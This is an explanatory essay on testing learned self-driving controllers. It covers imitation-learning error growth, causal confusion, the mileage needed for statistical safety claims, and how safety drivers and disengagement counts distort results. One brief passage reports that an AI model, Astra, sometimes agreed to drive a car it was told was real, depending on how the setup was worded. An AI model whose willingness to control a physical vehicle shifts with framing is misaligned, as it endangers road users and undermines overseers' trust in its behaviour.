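A simple calculation shows how serious drift can be for a controller trained by imitation. Suppose that, in situations that arise when its human teacher drives, the controller has probability e at each step of choosing a different action from the teacher. A drive lasts T steps, and each step is scored from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the worst outcome, such as being off the road).

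Until its first mistake, the controller drives exactly as the teacher would. The car is in familiar situations, and the chance of making the first mistake at any given step is at most e. After that, the car may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and the low error rate no longer applies. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1. If the first mistake comes at step t, it spoils at most T − t + 1 steps. Adding up all the points where the first mistake could occur gives

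extra cost ≤ e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a more general limit of e × T², where e is the average error rate over the drive. Their limit holds even if the mistakes cluster near the start. An ordinary image classifier's expected number of mistakes is e × T, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next one.

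For example, take a controller that makes ten decisions per second and errs once in 100,000 decisions:

| | One-minute drive | Ten-minute drive |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (T) | 600 | 6,000 |
| Chance of any mistake | 0.6% | 6% |
| Expected cost if each mistake affects one step | 0.006 steps | 0.06 steps |
| Expected cost in the worst case | 1.8 steps | 180 steps, or 18 seconds |

Making a drive ten times longer can raise the worst-case loss a hundredfold. The controller would also finish a one-minute course without a mistake more than 99% of the time, and testers would learn nothing from those runs about what it does after a mistake.

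Real driving usually goes better than the worst case, because a car that drifts 10 cm can often correct itself. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems that do reach the worst case. According to the summary in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing what training minimises can remove the harmful effect of task length when the controller picks from a fixed list of actions. Steering is continuous, however, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that is stable by itself. It also shows that expert data with good coverage of possible situations avoids the problem.

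DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a way of getting that coverage. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a controller on recordings of an expert.
2. They let the controller drive and record the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the controller and return to step 2.

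The controller now learns from its own bad positions as well as the expert's good ones. Ross and colleagues showed that the extra cost is then at most about u × T × e, apart from a small constant. Here e is the error rate in the situations the controller itself produces, and u is the most extra cost one mistake can add if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within two seconds, u is about 20 steps. With the same error rate as before, the limit for the ten-minute drive falls from 180 steps to 1.2. If recovery is impossible, for instance after the car has gone off a bridge, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

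Ross and colleagues trained a controller to drive in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

With a real car, step 2 means letting an unfinished controller make mistakes, and a closed course is a good place for that. But the controller then learns to recover from the mistakes it makes on that course. Recovery also depends on the space available. In DrivingBench, Astra once swung 5.4 m from the centreline and recovered. On many streets, that swing would have put it among oncoming traffic.

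### Causal confusion

A controller can choose the right action by relying on a cue that accompanies that action but does not cause it. This is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to brake from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human brakes. The model can match the human's braking almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, without detecting pedestrians. When the model drives, no human presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

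Giving a driving model more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where researchers trained two models that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. The model with past positions predicted held-out human driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The past positions revealed what the human had just been doing, which helped with prediction because people mostly continue doing what they were doing a moment ago.

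A held-out recording would not have exposed the problem, because the cue and the action still occur together in it. A closed course can have the same weakness. In the *Fail2Drive* work zones, PlanT 2.0 drove around the obstruction with a score of 100 until the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. Its score then fell to 0, although it still received the positions of the remaining objects. A course where every work zone had cones would not have revealed this failure.

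Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, looked for causal confusion by editing photographs of real street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. They made two altered versions of each scene, one without the pedestrian and one with the lighting changed to resemble night, and compared the paths that six published driving models planned for each version. A sensible driver would care much more about the pedestrian than the lighting, but in all six models, changing the lighting moved the planned path further than removing the pedestrian did, typically two to four times as far.

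In 787 cases, a model that had not been shown the pedestrian planned a path that would have passed within a metre of them. When shown the pedestrian, the model avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). A plan counted as avoidance if it moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Some models still looked safe in the collision figures. DiffusionDrive, for example, rarely reached the pedestrian because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had.

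The comparison shows that a low collision count can come from behavior that has little to do with detecting pedestrians. It does not show that the models would hit 98% of pedestrians on the road. Yang and colleagues tested single plans covering 2.5 seconds, often with an artificial speed as input, whereas a car on the road continually makes new plans. They also edited only the front camera image, though some of the models use several cameras.

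A model's explanations are not a reliable check either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a test of vision-language driving models in which the accuracy of the models' answers about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of their planned paths.

Developers can treat particular cases of this problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open driving model whose developers withheld two cues early in training. One was the car's own speed, which lets a model predict that the car will continue as before. The other was a set of points along the route, which a model may follow even when one lies off the road. The developers introduced both cues only after the model had learned to interpret camera images, and left out the route points in about three-quarters of the final training examples. This worked better than supplying the points from the start.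 But a developer has to suspect a cue before withholding it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier remedies and finds that none had been shown to work on a different form of the problem, except the laborious one of repeatedly asking an expert, as in DAgger.

### Whether more training data closes the gap

Many developers would reply that these failures come from small research models trained on too little data. A company with a large fleet has recordings of rain, roadworks, animals and badly parked lorries, so little on the road should be unfamiliar to its controller. The CARLA results are weak evidence against this argument because several of the models learned from a limited set of simulated objects.

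*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the reply. The researchers trained a family of models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles (about 9 million km). The models predicted the movements of several road users at once, including Waymo's own car. Prediction error fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power to train larger models on more data. Performance in closed-loop simulation also improved, which matters because better predictions of recorded driving do not always lead to better driving.

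Error fell predictably, as a power law, so each further reduction by the same proportion requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If, for illustration, error were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.25, halving the error would take 16 times as much computing power, and halving it again would increase the requirement by another factor of 16.

Rare events are a further difficulty. In 9 million km, an event that happens once per million km should appear about nine times, but one that happens once per 100 million km has about a 91% chance of not appearing at all. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that models need more data to capture less common kinds of driving. Searching for rare cases instead of recording more ordinary traffic seems to help. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that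 adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding random ones.

How developers use the data also matters. KE:SAI trained its small model on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, the model outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which had 80,000 hours of selected data. The comparison was not entirely even, because KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. Still, the result suggests that hours of data are a poor measure of how well a controller will handle new situations.

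More data therefore probably does make controllers safer, and a developer with a large, varied dataset has better grounds for confidence. But the scaling results do not show how a particular controller behaves in the rare situations that contribute most to the risk. Average performance over millions of ordinary moments can improve while performance in one dangerous situation stays the same. The developer still has to test for that situation, and can only do so after thinking of it or finding it in the recordings.

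Road closures illustrate the difficulty. The recordings in the Waymo study included construction zones and closed roads, but in June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after its cars drove into motorway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs closing the slip road. Those cars may not have used the research models, and the fault may have lain outside the learned parts. But Waymo had one of the largest driving datasets in the world and its own proving ground, and it still put cars on the road that could drive into a closed motorway.

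## How many trials a safety claim needs

A dangerous controller could pass a short test even on a course that matched the road perfectly. A controller that crashes once every 1,000 km is far worse than a human driver, but it has a 99% chance of completing a 10 km test without a crash. Inferring road safety from a pass therefore assumes that the test included enough trials to catch such a controller. Testers can often run enough trials for minor failures, but the distance required for deaths is enormous.

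### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a vehicle fails at a steady average rate of λ per kilometre, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it drives n kilometres without failing is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Testers choose a confidence level C, often 95%, and ask which failure rates would produce a clean drive less than 1 − C of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives the bound:

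λ < −ln(1 − C) / n

If a vehicle drives n km without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above about 3/n per km with 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. To show that a vehicle fails less than once per 1,000 km, they need about 3,000 km without a failure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same formula to an annex of ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The annex applies it to automatic emergency braking, which should not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

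A 95% confidence level means that a vehicle whose failure rate exceeds the bound would fail a test of this length at least 95% of the time. It does not mean the vehicle has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the vehicle before the test.

The bound holds only if the driving is representative of the ODD, the system stays the same throughout and failures are independent. Failures are rarely fully independent, since a car makes many decisions in a row about the same junction in the same light. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by driving software. If successes tend to come together, a long failure-free record is weaker evidence than its length suggests.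 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) recommends that assessors consider this possibility.

Testers also have to set the test distance in advance. If the vehicle fails partway, they cannot keep driving until the record looks good again, because a bad system would then pass more often than the stated 5%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that, if the failure is serious enough, the developer has to modify the system and start a new test. A team that reset the counter after every failure and changed nothing would eventually record a failure-free stretch of any length.

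### One clean lap and 299 clean laps

Astra's completed DrivingBench run covered a 127 m course. Even if we treat that as representative driving, the bound is 3.0 / 0.127, or about 24 failures per kilometre. The run therefore rules out only controllers that fail more often than about once every 42 m.

Even this is too favourable, because each model had up to three attempts and stopped at its first success. A controller that fails 24 times per kilometre has a 5% chance of a clean run on one attempt, but a 14% chance of at least one clean run in three attempts. Ramabadran and colleagues plan to run several independent trials per model.

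For repeated laps, counting passes is simpler. If a controller passes each lap with probability p, it passes N laps in a row with probability p^N. After N laps without a failure, the 95% lower confidence bound on p is therefore 0.05^(1/N).

| Clean laps in a row | Success rate supported | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.13 km |
| 10 | 74% | 1.3 km |
| 50 | 94% | 6.4 km |
| 299 | 99% | 38 km |
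| 2,995 | 99.9% | 380 km |

At Astra's pace, 299 laps would take nearly 24 hours of driving. The result would still be consistent with one failure every 100 laps, or every 12.7 km.

It would also apply only to that course. A car replaying recorded steering might pass all 299 laps. If the team ran the laps in batches of ten, and the weather or light made each batch pass or fail as a whole, the 299 laps would amount to about 30 independent observations and support a success rate of only 90%.

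### How far a vehicle must drive to show that it rarely kills

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show at 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse, without a single death during the test, the distance is

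n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

or about 442 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009.

The current figure is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, it would have been 252 million, so the requirement grew by 20 million miles in one year because human drivers became safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that held for the full year, the requirement would be 303 million miles.

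A national average is also a poor benchmark for a particular ODD. It includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving them out lowers the human death rate, which lengthens the test. Motorways are safer than most roads, so a system built for them has to meet a stricter standard. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, where showing a reduction in that rate would take about 6.6 billion km of test driving.

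### Why showing an improvement takes longer

The 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies. A system as safe as human drivers would be involved in an average of three deaths over that distance and would have a 5% chance of finishing with none. A system 20% safer than humans would pass 9% of the time, and one ten times safer would pass 74% of the time. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real improvement, and the no-deaths test has very little power unless the improvement is huge.

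To detect a modest improvement reliably, the test has to be long enough for deaths to occur and for the difference in numbers to stand out from chance. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the system's true, lower rate, the distance needed is

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5%, and using 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For a system 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock get about 11 billion miles, roughly 40 times the distance in the no-deaths test. In that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer system about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to be convincing. About 5 billion miles would be enough if the developer accepted a 50% chance of missing the improvement.

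The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are much harder to show. For a system 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so testers can measure them much sooner:

| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
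|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show an improvement when the true rate is 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large fleets can now drive enough miles to test claims about injuries. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. That is enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, but only about 2% of the distance needed to detect a 20% reduction in deaths.

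The figures for human drivers are less reliable for minor events, however. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. If a robotaxi company logs every scrape, a comparison with reported human crashes will make its cars look worse than they are.

A low injury rate also doesn't guarantee a low death rate. Among human drivers, there is roughly one death for every 70 reported injuries, but a learned controller may have a different ratio. It might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that causes a crash at motorway speed.

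Another way to shorten the test is to measure separately how often a trigger occurs and how often the car fails when it does. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car hits a pedestrian who steps out less than once per 10 million km. Testing this directly would take 30 million km of driving without such a collision. But if recordings show that someone steps out about once per 1,000 km, the car must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of these encounters, which about 30,000 staged encounters without a collision would show. The developer also has to allow for uncertainty in how often pedestrians step out.

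This is a good use for a closed course, but it depends on the staged pedestrians resembling real ones. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing test distance, including this one, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What people know before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles a vehicle has driven and the failures it has had. Developers also have evidence from design reviews, simulations and separate tests of parts. Bayesian methods include this evidence as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the road test, and then use Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the test results.

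The difficulty is choosing the prior. An assessor who has to give a probability for every possible failure rate will end up inventing most of those probabilities. This matters little when a test produces many failures, but when it produces none, the result can depend heavily on the invented probabilities.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

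After a drive without deaths, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It puts the assessor's confidence θ on the design goal ε, here one-hundredth of the human death rate, and the remaining 1 − θ practically at p, the highest rate that the claim allows. For a final probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the distance needed is then approximately

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

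Zhao and colleagues worked out the cases of 10% and 90% prior confidence, using the same human death rate as Kalra and Paddock. The formula gives the other two rows:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed to claim it is at least as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to Bayesian safety estimates. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test driving, so the safety claim rests entirely on the prior. Even at 90%, the assessor starts out nearly certain that the car kills someone less than once in 9 billion miles, which no road test could have shown.

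In reply, a co-author of the study argued in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple safety monitor, written without machine learning, that can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a monitor by established methods and check how often similar verified systems turned out to be sound.

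That is a reasonable basis for a prior, but it supports confidence in the monitor more than in the learned controller. A company whose car relies on a single end-to-end network would have trouble justifying 90%. The method is still useful because the assumption is explicit, so a sceptical regulator can replace 90% with 10% and see that the requirement grows sevenfold.

A single death can also greatly increase the mileage required. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, starting from 90% confidence, the method requires about 186 million miles if nobody dies but 3.9 billion after one death. The increase is so large because the assessor's statement is consistent with the car being almost perfect. A death would be extraordinarily unlikely for such a car, so under the least favourable prior it is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

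None of these methods solves the problem of timing. Waymo drove its 200 million miles without a human driver, so it gathered most of the evidence after deciding to remove the driver. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for making that decision in stages. A company starts with a limited deployment, uses the record so far to predict the chance of failure over the next period, and expands only as that prediction improves. This exposes fewer passengers and other road users to risk before the evidence is in, but does not eliminate that risk.

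### When the tested system changes

These calculations also assume that every mile comes from the same system, but developers of learned controllers change theirs often. Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 cover three software versions, so only part of its total mileage was driven by the current version.

Engineers can often work out which behaviours a correction to a hand-written rule could affect. But retraining can adjust parameters throughout a model, so training a controller to stop for horses could change how it responds to cyclists. New sensors can have a similar effect without retraining, because a camera that renders colours differently or is mounted at a different height gives the controller images unlike those it learned from.

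Widening the operational design domain (ODD) adds situations about which the miles already driven provide no evidence. For instance, Waymo's 2026 construction-zone recall involved a fault on motorways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that Waymo identified the affected cars from their software and driverless capabilities. Driving without incident on city streets could not have shown how the cars behaved in motorway roadworks.

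A general-purpose model's behaviour also depends on settings outside the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) includes standing instructions, filters and request routing, along with the model's parameters, in the system that a reliability claim covers. During the development of DrivingBench, Astra sometimes agreed to drive under one version of the setup, even though the instructions said that the car was real. It consistently refused under a later version, in which the observation tool identified the car as a physical vehicle. A provider that changed such wording after a test could change the car's behaviour without changing the model.

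Old evidence doesn't become worthless after a change, but it can lose value quickly. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for its developer to claim parity with human drivers under the 90% prior. The developer then releases a new version. The number of further clean miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

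- With 100% confidence, the new version needs no further miles.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90% prior does not apply to the new version. The assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

The same problem arises when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a car that drives in one city through winter and then summer, with an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. They criticise the common practice of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it, because the right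 amount usually lies in between.

Developers try to justify confidence in a new version by regression testing, which means rerunning the tests the old version passed. This is good at catching lost abilities. If the old version stopped for a child at dusk and the new one does not, rerunning that scenario will probably show it, and doing so in simulation takes little effort. In Zhao and colleagues' example, tests that raised an assessor's confidence from 80% to 99% would save about 150 million miles of driving.

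However, passing regression tests does not let developers count the old version's miles toward the new one. Passing 10,000 independent scenarios shows at best that the new version fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 scenarios of that kind. If a car meets one such scenario every 10 km, the new version could still fail once every 33,000 km, whereas human drivers in the United States have a reported crash about once every 850,000 km. As on a closed course, the tests also miss situations that nobody thought of, and developers may fit the model to the tests.

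Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, propose a systematic way to work out which evidence still supports a safety argument after a change. Engineers can keep a result if analysis shows that the change does not affect it. Otherwise they can repeat the check, which may be expensive if it is a physical test. After retraining an end-to-end controller, engineers will often have to repeat track and road tests, because they have no simple way to show that retraining left a particular behaviour unchanged.

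Waymo's problems with school buses show that a fault can affect only some versions of the software. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles covered software released on or after 20 August 2025 but before 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the safe driving of earlier versions was no evidence that later versions were free of it.

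NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* attributes the problem to software that gave too much weight to not blocking other vehicles and too little to staying still for the bus. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, later opened an investigation into similar incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the update.

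## What a safety driver's presence does to a test result

The mileage calculations above count every kilometre without a crash as a success for the controller. With a safety driver in the car, some of those kilometres are crash-free only because the driver braked or steered in time. The controller will lose that help once the company removes the driver, so testers need to know how much of the crash-free record depends on it.

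### What safety drivers do

*Order to Adopt*, the regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who watches the road, the vehicle and the automated driving system and can take over immediately. Candidates need three years with a valid licence, no more than one penalty point, no at-fault injury crash, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years.

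The industry's main guide is SAE J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). It incorporates the *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers. The 2019 text divides the safety driver's job into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle when one occurs. Trainees start in a classroom and practise evasive manoeuvres on a closed course, driving manually. They then supervise the automated driving system on the course, first while actors perform scripted movements and later while instructors introduce faults. They must pass a written test and a closed-course test before they supervise the system on public roads, at first alongside experienced staff.

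The consortium also recommends a 15-minute break every two hours, a ban on personal phones, and a camera or similar device that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For early testing, it recommends a second person in the car so that the driver doesn't have to take notes or watch a screen.

J3018 does not apply to closed-course tests and does not cover collecting data on how well safety drivers perform. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, praises it as a starting point but criticises it for seeming to assume that trained drivers will make testing safe. He wants companies to monitor how effective their drivers are. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) has since added an examination for individual drivers. An examination can show that a driver has the necessary skills,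 but not how many errors that driver would miss during a month of mostly uneventful trips.

### Owners, passenger-seat monitors and remote assistants

Like a safety driver, the owner of a car with a Level 2 feature has to watch the road and correct the system, but nobody selects or trains owners for the task or makes them take breaks. Trained safety drivers may therefore achieve a better record with the feature than owners will. The NTSB has recommended that all new Level 2 cars have driver monitoring that can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

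A monitor in the passenger seat has much the same view as a safety driver but cannot easily reach the pedals, and may have only a button that stops the car. This person would not count as a test driver in California. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAE International's definitions even allow a "remote driver" to sit inside the vehicle, if the person is outside the driver's seat and doesn't use the built-in controls. A company can therefore truthfully report a test with nobody in the driver's seat even if someone in the car supervised it throughout.

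A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice over a wireless link, such as how to get past an obstruction. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) argues that such help works only once the vehicle has stopped. Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, a competing approach, but it is hard to see how advice over a network could correct a sudden swerve. California does require remote assistants to be able to stop the vehicle.

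Remote assistance has more influence on whether a vehicle completes its trips. If the company will provide the same help in service, the help is part of the system and the test result can include it. But a test with one assistant per car is weak evidence about a service in which each assistant looks after dozens. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the help in a test matches the help in service. After questioning the companies, US Senator Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked NHTSA to investigate.

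### How supervision changes the crash rate

Suppose a controller makes dangerous errors at a rate of r per kilometre, where a dangerous error is one that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. If the safety driver catches a share c of them, then

observed crash rate = r × (1 − c)

With c = 0.99, a controller that makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres crashes only once in that distance. The supervised record looks 100 times better than the controller would be alone. Working backwards, the same record of one crash per million kilometres is consistent with very different controllers:

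| Share of dangerous errors the driver catches | Dangerous errors per million km |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

The better the safety driver, the less we can learn about the controller from a clean record. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company has to test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can start driverless testing. If it does so without a crash, the zero-failure bound on the supervised crash rate is about one per 16,700 miles. If its drivers catch 99% of dangerous errors, the bound for the controller alone is about one dangerous error per 167 miles. The state also asks for other evidence, including reports of system failures and a description of the company's safety case, a structured argument that the system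 is acceptably safe.

Companies rarely measure c, partly because it is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that c is at least 99%, a driver would have to catch 299 dangerous errors in a row, by the same calculation that gave 299 clean laps. Instructors can stage errors on a closed course, but drivers there know that something is likely to go wrong. Introducing faults on public roads would give more realistic results, but the consortium rightly says that nobody should do it.

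Safety drivers catch some types of error more often than others. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 slow errors, such as drifting towards a parked car, and 10 sudden ones, such as swerving into the next lane. If the driver catches 99.9% of the slow errors and half of the sudden ones, and every missed error causes a crash, slow errors will cause one crash and sudden errors five. An engineer who looked only at crashes would give priority to the swerving, although without a driver the slow errors would cause 100 times as many crashes as the sudden ones.

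Improving the controller can also change c, the share of dangerous errors that the driver catches. The consortium warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. If an update halves the rate of dangerous errors but c falls from 99% to 98%, the crash rate stays the same. A new software version may also fail in places where the driver has learned to trust the old one. The formula leaves out crashes that the driver causes, for example by braking so hard that the car behind cannot stop.

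On a closed course, testers can avoid much of the safety driver's effect on the result by counting every rescue as a failure, as in DrivingBench, where the attempt ended when the human intervened. On public roads, they can similarly count interventions as well as crashes.

### What disengagement counts measure

California used to require companies to report their disengagements, and readers often ranked the companies' technology by distance driven per disengagement. The regulation, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium quoted it in 2019, covered cases where the technology had detected a failure or where safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If a driver always takes over outside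 a school, those takeovers would count under the department's description, but arguably not under the regulation's wording.

Two companies could therefore report different disengagement figures for the same driving. Companies also tested on different roads, and one that sought out difficult junctions would have more disengagements than one that repeated an easy route. The consortium avoids the word "disengagement" because people use it for any switch to manual driving, including when a test has finished or the driver needs a rest. The Ohio project's count, for instance, included failed attempts to switch the system back on.

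Company policy on when drivers should take over can matter even more. Imagine two companies with identical controllers, each of which makes 100 dangerous errors over the same distance:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to drivers | Take over at the first doubt | Take over only when a crash is imminent |
| Disengagements | 1,000 | 90 |
| Dangerous errors caught | 99 | 90 |
| Crashes | 1 | 10 |

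Company B has one-eleventh as many disengagements as Company A but ten times as many crashes. If investors, journalists or regulators reward low disengagement counts, Company A has a reason to copy Company B's policy. Its drivers would then wait longer before intervening, which would lower the reported count but make testing more dangerous, because they would have less time to correct a real error.

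The 2026 rules dropped disengagement reports, which the department said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Industry commenters had asked for this change. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the exact reporting duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver. The duties also cover collisions, vehicles that get stuck and, newly, hard braking.

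The new measure no longer penalises a company for precautionary takeovers, which removes much of the bad incentive. But companies must now interpret what counts as a system failure. A learned controller can misjudge a gap in traffic while every component works as designed. The rules count degraded performance as a system failure, but a company might argue that a single bad decision is neither a malfunction nor a degradation. The reports would then omit some of the errors that matter most when there is no safety driver. Reports of hard braking may reveal a few of these errors, but not those where the car failed to brake.

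### Simulating what would have happened

To find out which interventions prevented a crash, engineers can use counterfactual replay. They take the vehicle's recording from a few seconds before the takeover and rebuild the scene in a simulator, with the same road layout, positions and speeds. They then run the driving software without the human's intervention and see whether the simulated car hits anything. By repeating the simulation with slightly different assumptions, they can estimate the probability pᵢ that intervention i prevented a crash. The controller's own rate of dangerous errors is then approximately

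r ≈ (actual crashes + Σ pᵢ) / distance

If a fleet had two crashes and 300 interventions in a million kilometres, and the interventions had an average 4% chance of having prevented a crash, then the drivers prevented an estimated 12 crashes. Adding the two crashes that happened gives an estimate of 14 dangerous errors per million kilometres. The estimate of c is 12 out of 14, or 86%. Precautionary takeovers add almost nothing to the total, so a company can encourage them without making its controller look worse.

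The weakness is that the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. Suppose the test car begins to pull out 10 m in front of a car that is travelling 5 m/s faster, and the safety driver steers back. Without the intervention, the cars would have collided after two seconds if the other driver did nothing. If that driver had begun braking at 4 m/s² after one second, the gap would have shrunk to 5 m, and the driver would have needed 3.1 m of it to slow to the test car's speed. If the driver had begun braking after 1.5 seconds, the gap would have been 2.5 m, and the cars would have collided. In this example, whether the controller's error counts as dangerous depends on a half-second difference in the other driver's assumed reaction time.

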